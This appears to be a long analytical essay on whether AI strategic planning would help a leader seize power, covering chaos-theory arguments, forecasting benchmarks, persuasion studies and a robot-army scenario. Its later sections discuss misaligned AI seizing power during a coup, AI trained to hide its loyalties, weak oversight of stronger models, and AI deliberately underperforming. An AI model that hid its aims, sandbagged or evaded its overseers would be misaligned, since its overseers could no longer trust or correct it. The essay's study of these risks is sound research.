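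In the table, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. This fits the argument poorly, because running a large firm presumably means planning further ahead and dealing with more people. Chief executives of the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers and political scientists. This may be because large firms have more applicants to choose from, but they do seem to choose people who reason better.

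The data also show who gets a job, not how well they do it. Another LessWrong reader said it was well established that some chief executives consistently get better results than others, which would be odd if long-term outcomes were mostly noise. Barak and Edelman accept that leaders can have talent, but doubt that it transfers as reliably as talent for chess or mathematics. One of their examples is Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but much less so at NeXT.

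Edelman later agreed, in a comment on the LessWrong version of Barak and Edelman's essay, that its point about chief executives might be its weakest. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning in complex systems was very hard to find, which was a major reason for his uncertainty about their thesis. He added that even if cleverer chief executives performed better, short-term AI might give an ordinary chief executive the same improvement. The Swedish scores are therefore weak evidence about the strategic edge, in either direction.

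### Whether chaos theory applies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems keep moving among states within fixed bounds, and over time their starting point stops mattering. The weather is roughly like this, since today's wind has no bearing on the chance of rain a year from now.

Kosoy pointed out that societies can keep moving in one direction. People accumulate resources and develop technology, and neither process has a limit that matters over the length of a plan. Economies have grown for a very long time without settling into a stable pattern. An early advantage can therefore last and grow, even if nobody can predict the events along the way. For example, a party that gains members and money every year may be much stronger in ten years.

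Barak replied that such a system combines a long-run trend, which a fairly simple rule describes about as well as anything can, with a chaotic component that amounts to noise over long periods. He said that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and cited theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Over a long horizon, most of the accuracy would therefore come from the simple rule.

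Kosoy was not persuaded and asked for a more rigorous version of the claim. In her view, many processes run at once at different speeds, and the fast ones influence the slow ones. A planner can decide where a slow process should end up and work backwards to what has to happen this year and this week. Such a plan could span decades without anyone having to predict a particular day decades ahead.

The strategic edge depends on whether using the slow processes takes exceptional intelligence. Kosoy gives good reasons to think long-term planning can work, and political parties and companies do build up strength over decades. But human planners can also see that money and loyal supporters will be useful later. If Barak is right that simple rules capture most of what is predictable about such trends, AI planners would gain little from being cleverer. Neither offered evidence from politics, so their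 exchange does not show how much an exceptional planner could improve on a simple rule.

### Simple plans and quick corrections

A strategist can also choose plans that don't require much prediction. *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that no player can plan many bounces ahead, so players often improve by avoiding situations that require it. In politics, a plan with a wide margin of support can succeed even if the planner has misjudged several people, but a plan that depends on one commander's exact state of mind probably can't.

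Another option is to correct the plan often. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, even though they can't predict it more than about ten days ahead. To keep control, they would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties appear. In her contest with the court, the president could likewise wait for each ruling before deciding what to do next. One LessWrong reader observed that beating an opponent often requires being only one step ahead. An adviser who could predict events two weeks ahead would be valuable against opponents who could predict only one, even if nobody could predict the following year.

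AI Impacts also disputes the idea that strategy takes less skill once detailed prediction fails, because someone still has to work out which rules of thumb to use and when, which can be difficult. It thinks that each further increase in intelligence adds less in these conditions. It concludes that Barak and Edelman give reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and very capable AI, but do not show that the gap is close to zero. This seems the fairest reading of their argument.

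However, these objections support strategy in general more than AI planning in particular. Human planners can choose simple plans too. Frequent correction breaks a long plan into short steps, which suit short-horizon AI. The president could use such an AI to forecast each ruling and keep the choice of aims for herself and her confidants. An AI planner would then have its clearest advantage in plans whose benefits come only after a long series of moves, like a queen sacrifice in chess, and those plans are the most exposed to unpredictable events.

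Speed could still favour AI planning. If the opposition changed course every hour, a president who had to consult two confidants before each move would fall behind. Courts and legislatures usually take days or months to act, so speed matters less in a gradual executive coup than in a military one.

Barak and Edelman do not appear to have published a revised version of their argument, but both qualified it in the comments on the original. Edelman accepted that the argument should change people's estimates of the risk from AI but did not rule out a catastrophe. Barak said he was not claiming that an AI chief executive would be worse than a human one, only that it would not dominate the way a chess program dominates a human player. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked whether Barak expected AI systems in 2026 to be unable to work on their own for long periods. Barak replied that he expected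 them to break long tasks into short pieces that make progress people can understand, as a self-driving car might cross the United States one stretch at a time. His view is therefore consistent with AI systems that work for hours without help. Such systems would be evidence against it only if they succeeded through long plans whose individual steps made no visible progress.

### A toy model of skill and luck

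A toy model shows how unpredictability reduces the value of better strategy. Two sides compete, and each side's result is its skill plus luck. The luck is random and independent for each side, and follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The side with the higher result wins. If one side's skill is greater by d, its chance of winning is

Φ(d / (s × √2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below x. The √2 is there because both sides have luck, and the difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw alone.

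| Luck (s) | Skill gap of 2 | Skill gap of 4 | Skill gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 76% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 61% | 71% | 92% |
| 10 | 56% | 61% | 76% |

Suppose the president and her opponents are evenly matched when she uses human planners, so she has a 50% chance of success. An AI planner then raises her skill by 2. If luck is small (s = 1), her chance rises to about 92%, which is a strategic edge of 42 percentage points. If luck is large (s = 5), the same planner raises her chance to only about 61%, an edge of 11 points.

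More luck can also increase the edge when the plotter starts far behind. Suppose that the president starts 4 points behind, perhaps because she has few allies in the army. With s = 1, the same AI planner raises her chance from 0.2% to about 8%, an edge of just under 8 percentage points. With s = 5, it raises her chance from 29% to 39%, an edge of about 10 percentage points. When luck plays a small role, the side that starts far behind will almost certainly lose, so a somewhat better plan helps less. Better advice may therefore be worth more to a weak plotter in an unpredictable contest than in a more predictable one.

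In the model, a large enough lead in skill can overcome any fixed amount of luck. At s = 5, for example, a lead of 10 gives a 92% chance of winning. A critic who expects AI to be vastly better than humans at strategy can therefore accept that politics involves a lot of luck. Barak and Edelman disagree with such critics because they make the stronger claim that, beyond a certain horizon, even a far more intelligent planner can't gain a large lead.

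Repeated rounds favour the more skilful side. If the results of n rounds add up and luck is independent each time, the total skill gap grows in proportion to n, but the typical size of the luck grows only in proportion to √n. The more skilful side's chance of winning is Φ(d × √n / (s × √2)), where d is the skill gap per round and s is the standard deviation of each side's luck per round. With d = 2 and s = 5, it rises from 61% after one round to 81% after 10 and 92% after 25. Kosoy's point about accumulation matters because a small advantage can become decisive if each side keeps what it wins.

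A gradual executive coup could resemble this long contest, since a president who wins a vote this year may keep the benefit next year. But the calculation would be misleading if one defeat could put her in prison, or if a recession hurt her in every round. And if her opponents planned better than she did, they would have the advantage.

### When people do not follow the plan

Even an excellent plan achieves nothing if the people who have to carry it out ignore it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) examines this problem in what Gans describes as a thought experiment about future AI running a firm's strategy. It is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and has not been peer reviewed. Gans builds on a theory by the economist Eric van den Steen, who defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the other choices.

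In the model, each manager makes one decision. Each decision has its own right answer, but the firm also benefits when the decisions fit together. A strategist studies one decision and recommends a choice. If the strategist controls that decision, they can impose the choice. Otherwise they have to rely on influencing the manager, who may not agree.

Let a be the strategist's chance of being right, b the manager's, and r the probability that the manager follows the recommendation. With influence alone, the chance that the decision is right is

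r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Advice raises the share of decisions the manager gets right by r × (a − b), where r is how often the manager follows the advice, a is how often the strategist is right, and b is how often the manager is right alone. If the strategist is right 90% of the time and the manager 60%, a manager who always follows the advice is right 90% of the time. A manager who follows it eight times in ten is right 84% of the time, and one who follows it four times in ten is right 72% of the time, a gain of only 12 of the possible 30 percentage points.

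Gans assumes that AI will be most convincing where data are plentiful and least convincing where decisions depend on judgement. He illustrates this with invented figures for a firm entering a new market. Managers follow an AI strategist's advice 40% of the time and a human's 80% of the time. The AI is right 70% of the time, the human 80%, and managers acting on their own judgement 60%. By his formula, the decision is right 64% of the time with AI advice and 76% with human advice. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the figure would still be only 72%, so a better strategist can produce worse decisions if managers are less likely to follow its advice.

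A power grab is more like entering a new market than optimising a supply chain, which is Gans's example of a decision with rich data. It has few close precedents, and people have to act before they can see whether the plan is working. But we can't tell from Gans's model how readily officials would follow AI advice. Gans also acknowledges that his contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people relies on stereotypes and may be unfounded.

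The president can also avoid part of the problem by presenting the AI's plan as her own. Van den Steen found that strategies work better when they come from the person who controls the important decisions, because others then expect that person to follow through. A commander who is guessing what the other commanders will do needs to believe in the president's resolve, and may never learn who wrote the plan. In the comments on Barak and Edelman, Barak argued that people choose leaders largely because they believe those leaders share their interests, so an AI would have trouble winning the same trust. A human leader with an AI adviser has less of this problem.

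The president still has to believe the advice. If she follows the parts she understands and replaces the rest with her own ideas, the steps may not fit together. In Gans's model, making decisions fit together can be worth more than getting any one of them right. So she might do better with a simpler plan that she and her confidants carry out in full than with a brilliant one that they only partly follow.

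Explaining the plan could make people more willing to follow it. Gans suggests that an AI strategist could discuss its reasoning with every manager at once, which no human chief executive has time to do. A president who wanted to keep her real aim secret would benefit little from this, because the AI could explain a lawful-looking reform to thousands of officials but not how the reform was meant to keep her in office.

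Control would remove the need to persuade people, and Gans finds that control adds the most value when people are least willing to follow advice. AI systems that obeyed only the president could give her that control and the full benefit of any improvement in her strategy. But if Davidson is right that the strategy would be obvious by then, there might be little left to improve.

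## How AI compares with human experts at strategic work

In 2025, several researchers gave reasons to expect AI to be slow to surpass people at political strategy, even as it improved quickly at other things. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest.

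They think that much of the error in fields like these can't be eliminated, because events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit. This claim goes further than Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons, since it would apply to next month's election too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, replies that our understanding is too limited for us to tell how random the world is. For example, people's predictions of protein structure levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

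Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to learn strategic planning somewhat later than coding and mathematics, because in those fields a computer can check an answer and reward the system for getting it right. To learn strategy the same way, a system would need to see a situation, an action and the eventual result, after a complicated society had reacted. Historical writing contains many such cases, but the lessons are hard to extract. Davidson thought developers might eventually build training that drew on history, simple artificial environments and attempts to achieve things in the real world.

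If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI forecasters should improve until they are about as good as skilled people and then level off. If Davidson is right, AI should master the parts of strategy with quick, clear feedback well before the rest.

### Forecasting against superforecasters

Forecasting has clear feedback because every question eventually gets an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses two types of question, which count equally towards the overall score. Dataset questions use templates filled in with regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

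*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters still ranked first, and AI systems second and third, when the institute released its first results from outside teams. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, claims that the system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, but calls the test relatively easy.

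The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems on the institute's own leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer. On market questions, Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table by July.

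Results described as "statistically indistinguishable" can't rule out a modest difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters, in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute considers these results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

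The human baseline is also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Even in 2024, an average of only eight superforecasters answered each question, and the baseline was their median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons.

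A further problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), compared forecasters' results with that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. (With 527 tests at the usual 5% standard, about 26 would look like successes by luck.) Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

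The president would be asking questions that no public prediction market covers, such as whether her chief of staff will talk to prosecutors or how a judge will react to a decree that only three people know about. A system that is excellent at making small adjustments to a good public estimate might perform much worse without one.

### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run live contests between AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the Pros were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

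Metaculus published a closer result for the January to April 2026 season. Ten Pros and the ten best-performing AI systems, or bots, forecast the same 99 questions. Metaculus had chosen the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect which bots were selected. The questions covered politics, elections, geopolitics, business, science and sport; 63 had yes-or-no answers, 27 had numeric answers and 9 were multiple choice. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast.

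For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(b / h),

where b is the probability the bot team gave the event and h is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below translates each average score into a single example, in which an event happens after the Pros gave it an 80% chance.

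| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bot team's equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |

The bots went from clearly behind the Pros to nearly level with them in about a year, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Individually, though, nine of the ten Pros still outscored every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

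On 5 September 2026 a bot won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, and other bots came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants predicted, for example, the price of oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A bot from the company Preseen had come third in the spring Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the company.

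The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. Its hundreds of human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions reached only about four months ahead. The scoring rewarded being closest to the truth for longest, which helps a bot that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. Its author thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions, and now thinks it is close.

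Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. AI has caught up with trained forecasters on short-term questions without clearly passing them. A list of dated predictions on Ren's newsletter gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI by the end of November 2026. The results so far fit two explanations equally well. Skilled people may be close to the limit of what anyone can know, in which case AI will soon stop improving. Or AI may keep improving past the human level.

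An AI that only matches the best forecasters could still be valuable to a plotter, who can't consult them. The president can't ask ten Pros to spend three days discussing whether her court will give way, but she could run ten copies or versions of an AI system in private. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The same article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. If the president's confidants are ordinary forecasters and the AI matches superforecasters on her questions, she might see events coming months earlier.

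The leader of a power grab could get advice from short-horizon AI while still planning with her confidants. In chess, people eventually had nothing to add to such a partnership. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* dates the end of the human contribution to about 2013. The same may happen in political forecasting, although people can still find out things that no computer has access to, such as what the chief of staff said at dinner.

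### From predicting events to choosing actions

An accurate forecast helps the president avoid attempts that would fail, but it doesn't make any given attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose the constitutional court would back down in half the situations she might face. If she always confronts it, she wins half the time. Suppose instead that an adviser predicts the court's response correctly 75% of the time, and she acts only when the adviser expects it to back down. She then confronts the court in half the situations and wins 75% of those confrontations. Overall, she wins 37.5% of the time, loses 12.5% of the time and otherwise does nothing.

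The adviser has cut her defeats by three-quarters, but she also wins less often because she sometimes holds back when she would have won. The forecasts could be decisive if she is unwilling to act at even odds. To win more often overall, she needs an adviser who can find a move that makes the court more likely to back down.

Finding a good strategy requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, partly, it seemed, because they misunderstood the questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at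 conditional forecasting, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

Even a correct conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose 100 past leaders wanted to stay in office, and 50 faced weak courts while 50 faced strong ones. Leaders with weak courts stayed in office 80% of the time and leaders with strong courts 20% of the time, whether or not they confronted the court. But leaders prefer to confront courts they expect to beat, so 40 of those with weak courts did so and only 10 of those with strong courts did.

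Of the 50 leaders who confront their courts, 34 (68%) stay in office, compared with 16 (32%) of the 50 who don't. A forecaster who knew only that a leader had confronted the court would be right to give that leader a 68% chance of staying in office. But confrontation has no effect on whether leaders stay in office in this example, so a president would be wrong to conclude that it would double her chances.

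Someone planning a power grab needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't and everything else stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten describes how AI might produce one by adding relevant background facts, such as whether a court was already weak, to a conditional forecast. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The method also depends on knowing which facts matter.

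Weak feedback, the problem Davidson raised, is worse for choosing actions than for predicting events. Forecasting companies can limit an AI system to the information available on some past date, ask it what happened next, check the answer and try again with different instructions as often as they like, because the system's prediction doesn't change what happened. But if a system recommends a different action from the one a leader took, they can't check the recommendation against the historical record, because nobody knows what would have followed.

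AI's best forecasting results also come from methods that suit ordinary events better than unprecedented ones. Telling the Future argues that AI's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. This approach can fail where the past is a poor guide, and there are few precedents for a power grab in a mature democracy and none for one that uses advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

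The people in a power grab also react to the plan. A forecast of how many cars a company will deliver has almost no effect on the deliveries, but if the president acts on a forecast that the court will stay quiet, the judges will see what she is doing and may change their minds. Tournament questions rarely test forecasts of such reactions, and the organisers of the Metaculus contest hid the forecasts while it was running.

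### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

AI is clearly better than skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

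The human persuaders were skilled and had strong financial incentives to do well. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, also took part and earned £140 an hour. The most persuasive members of these groups could win up to £1,000.

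| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. After the researchers allowed for luck, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

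AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

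This explanation weakens an inference Davidson drew from earlier research. He told AXRP that studies placing AI near the top percentile of human persuaders had made him think AI might be very good at political manoeuvring, since persuasion is part of it. If AI had won because it understood people better than the debaters did, that understanding might help it divide an opposition or judge when a general was wavering. Speed and volume are less useful with those tasks. But even the slowed-down AI matched some of the world's best debaters, so it was at least a fairly good judge of what would convince people.

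The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their self-interest, which these experiments don't test directly. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a real but tiny sacrifice for a cause many people already approve of, whereas an official who helps a president break the law risks prison. AI has clearly passed trained humans at changing opinions by text, but these experiments don't show how well it would persuade someone to take such a risk.

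Most of the effect also faded. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. AI persuasion could help a short campaign just before a vote, but a takeover lasting years would have to keep repeating it. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

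Holding a coalition together differs from persuading a stranger. The participants had never met their persuader and had nothing to lose by agreeing. A commander deciding whether to back the president knows her, remembers whether she kept her last promise, and can call other commanders to check what she says. If Singh is right that officers try to join the winning side, 37 claims about the merits of her cause may matter less than one believable sign that the other commanders have already agreed to back her. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians and negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

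The president would not need an AI planner to use AI persuasion where it would help her most. Her confidants could choose the message and the audience, have AI hold thousands of text conversations, and survey people to see whether their opinions had changed. The AI would be executing a human plan, so its persuasion would not count towards the strategic advantage of AI advice.

### Games, simulated crises and real politics

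Games test choices as well as predictions. In 2022 Meta built CICERO, an AI system that did well against people in online games of Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. CICERO combined a language model with planning software made for the game, so its success is weak evidence about the general-purpose systems a president might consult today.

More recent work puts general language models into strategic roles. Kenneth Payne, who studies military strategy, has had them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Other researchers have had models run simulated businesses, ordering stock and setting prices over many simulated months. These exercises are closer to planning than forecasting questions are, because each choice changes what the model faces next. But a simulated crisis between language models can show how they bluff, threaten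 and back down, but not whether an experienced diplomat would have beaten them. The business simulations are also limited, because their designers decide in advance how customers respond to prices.

Fixed rules let researchers replay a decision. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how much difference it makes. They can then ask AI systems to predict the difference and compare the predictions with the results. In the example of the 100 leaders, replaying each case with and without a confrontation would show that confronting the court changed nothing.

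Replays could also help AI learn strategy. Davidson mentioned simple artificial environments as one possible source of training. A system could play out thousands of imaginary constitutional crises in the time a real one takes. But what it learned would be only as good as the simulated judges and generals. If the designers assumed that courts usually give in to popular presidents, the system would learn to rely on that even if it was false. Real opponents can also do things no designer thought of. A court can invent a legal doctrine, a legislature can change its procedures, and a general can refuse an order that every simulated general obeyed.

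So far, progress has roughly followed the order Davidson expected. AI systems were solving important open problems in mathematics by 2026, and at about the same time they reached the level of top forecasters on short-term questions, where feedback is clear. They seemed to be behind on conditional questions, which are closer to planning. This is consistent with his explanation but does not confirm it, because the tests of forecasting and persuasion do not measure strategic planning as a whole.

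None of these studies compares AI with experienced political strategists on real long-term outcomes. Metaculus's Pros are experts at prediction, and the debaters and canvassers are experts at persuasion. A direct comparison would need many leaders to follow AI advice for years while others in similar positions followed human advisers. Researchers would need nearly 400 attempts in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% by the usual statistical standards, but Goldsmith's database contains only 147 self-coups worldwide over more than seventy years.

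## What handing over only the execution requires

Nobody has shown that AI can plan a power grab better than an experienced strategist, and the fictional president can't be sure whose goals an AI planner would serve. She might decide to leave the planning to people. This would protect her only if people can produce a good enough plan and AI can carry it out without her having to trust it as she would an adviser.

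### A plan that needs no genius

In the AXRP interview, Davidson used a story about a robot army to argue that human planning could be good enough. In the story, tension between the United States and China is rising, and the US is hurrying to put AI into its armed forces. The head of state insists that military AI should follow the orders of the commander-in-chief, just as earlier drones did without checking whether an order was legal. Critics object that this would let him stage a coup. But he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing people who oppose him, and he gets his way.

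Once the machines obey him, he can ignore one check on his power after another. Davidson expects him to use no more force than he needs, because it helps him if people still see his rule as legitimate.

Davidson called this strategy obvious because it consists only of having the machines obey one person, so it doesn't require a clever adviser. The difficulty is political, and the head of state already has much of what he needs to overcome it. Filan noted that a US president would even have a legal argument, since he is commander-in-chief and a prominent legal theory gives him sole control of the executive branch. Davidson thought the Constitution was clearly meant to limit such control, but he wasn't confident that its text would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

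Opponents with equally good AI would have trouble undoing the result. Officials who still make their own decisions can consult any AI they like, but outsiders can't simply load different software onto army robots that the government controls. An opponent's AI could recommend actions but would have no legal authority to take them.

Davidson thought strategic advice would mainly help a leader get loyal AI adopted, and he was much less sure it would be enough alone. He made an exception for people who believe what he called the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence, in which AI quickly develops powerful weapons outside the regular armed forces. That route would depend much more on engineering than on political advice.

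The robot-army story is most convincing for someone who already leads a state. The fictional president leads one, but her legislature could refuse to buy the robots. A better strategist might help her get the purchase approved, as with any difficult bill. For a colonel or a company head, getting loyal AI installed could be most of the problem, so good advice might help more.

A similar view of human planners came up in the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay. A reader argued that AI could take over without superhuman foresight, by gathering money and influence until it was strong enough to act. Edelman asked why AI would be more likely to do this than people with long-term goals and help from short-horizon AI. The reader replied that a competent human with such help plausibly could take over the same way, and classed this as misuse of AI, not an alignment failure. Edelman answered that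 coordination and mutual deterrence might then stop both kinds of takeover, as long as the AI wasn't much more capable than its human opponents.

The reader's reply was brief and didn't explain how a human takeover would happen, so it is weak evidence. It carries some weight because the reader agreed with Barak and Edelman about human planners even while criticising them. Gathering strength until an opportunity arises is also about as obvious a strategy as building a loyal army.

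### Why a coup leader has to trust AI anyway

Even with a good human plan, the president might still have to trust AI. Finnveden, who wrote the Forethought report with Davidson and Hadshar, argued in an online discussion that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. To take power, the leader would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use people to control it because most people would oppose the coup.

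A company that uses AI to run a warehouse can pay staff to inspect the system's records, test it and switch it off if it misbehaves. The president could hire similar people to watch an AI-run army. But anyone who understood the system well enough to notice that it wasn't obeying her could also notice that it was obeying only her. These people may expose her if she keeps them, but without them she may not find out that the army has stopped obeying her.

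Finnveden's argument applies no matter who made the plan. In the same discussion, another participant listed things a person attempting a takeover might do that would greatly increase the danger from AI. The list included training AI to hide its loyalties, deploying it widely without proper safeguards, putting one company's AI into the armed forces, and following an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it. By planning with her confidants, the president avoids only the last of these.

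The president might try to use some AI systems to watch others, but she would have to trust the overseers. In a separate exchange, a commenter told Finnveden about an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger model. Finnveden suspected that this worked because the people and the AI were good at different things, and he saw no reason to expect the same benefit once AI was better at everything. One proposal for that situation is to give the AI overseers more computing power than the systems they watch, but he thought the experiment provided little evidence about whether that would work.

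Finnveden's argument is strongest for a secret plot. In Davidson's story, the head of state acts openly and claims a legal right to the army's obedience. Engineers who accepted that claim could test the robots thoroughly for faults, foreign hacking and disobedience, and see this as ordinary work. A popular president might keep their help for a long time. They would be most likely to withdraw it when she gave a plainly illegal order, which is when she would most need to know whether the robots would obey.

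The head of state in Davidson's scenario needs an obedient army but not a brilliant adviser. Davidson doesn't deny that this leader has to trust the army's AI. He told AXRP that a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army, though one who wrongly believed it was aligned might do so.

### Obedience on a task and good faith over years

To hand over only the execution, the president needs AI to do what she asks on tasks with clear limits. Handing over the planning would require it to keep working towards her aims for years, during which she may be unable to tell whether its recommendations were good.

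Tests can give fairly precise assurance about repeated tasks. Suppose that a system fails at a task with probability f, independently each time. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − f)^n.

A system that failed 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. If the president's system passes all 300, she can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%. More generally, n tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 3/n. She could collect this kind of evidence about payroll or translation, but not about a plan for staying in power, because she will probably carry out only one.

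Finnveden describes conditions that make it especially hard to detect or correct AI that deliberately performs below its ability. People may be unable to recognise good performance, the AI may need many examples to learn from, or few examples may exist. He thinks many important tasks have these features. Planning a power grab is one of them, since good plans are hard to recognise and there are few past cases.

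Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Physicists took a long time to discover quantum mechanics, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. The president's confidants might likewise be able to assess a plan they could not have invented. However, they have no equivalent of the physicists' experiments for testing a prediction about how a court will react next spring.

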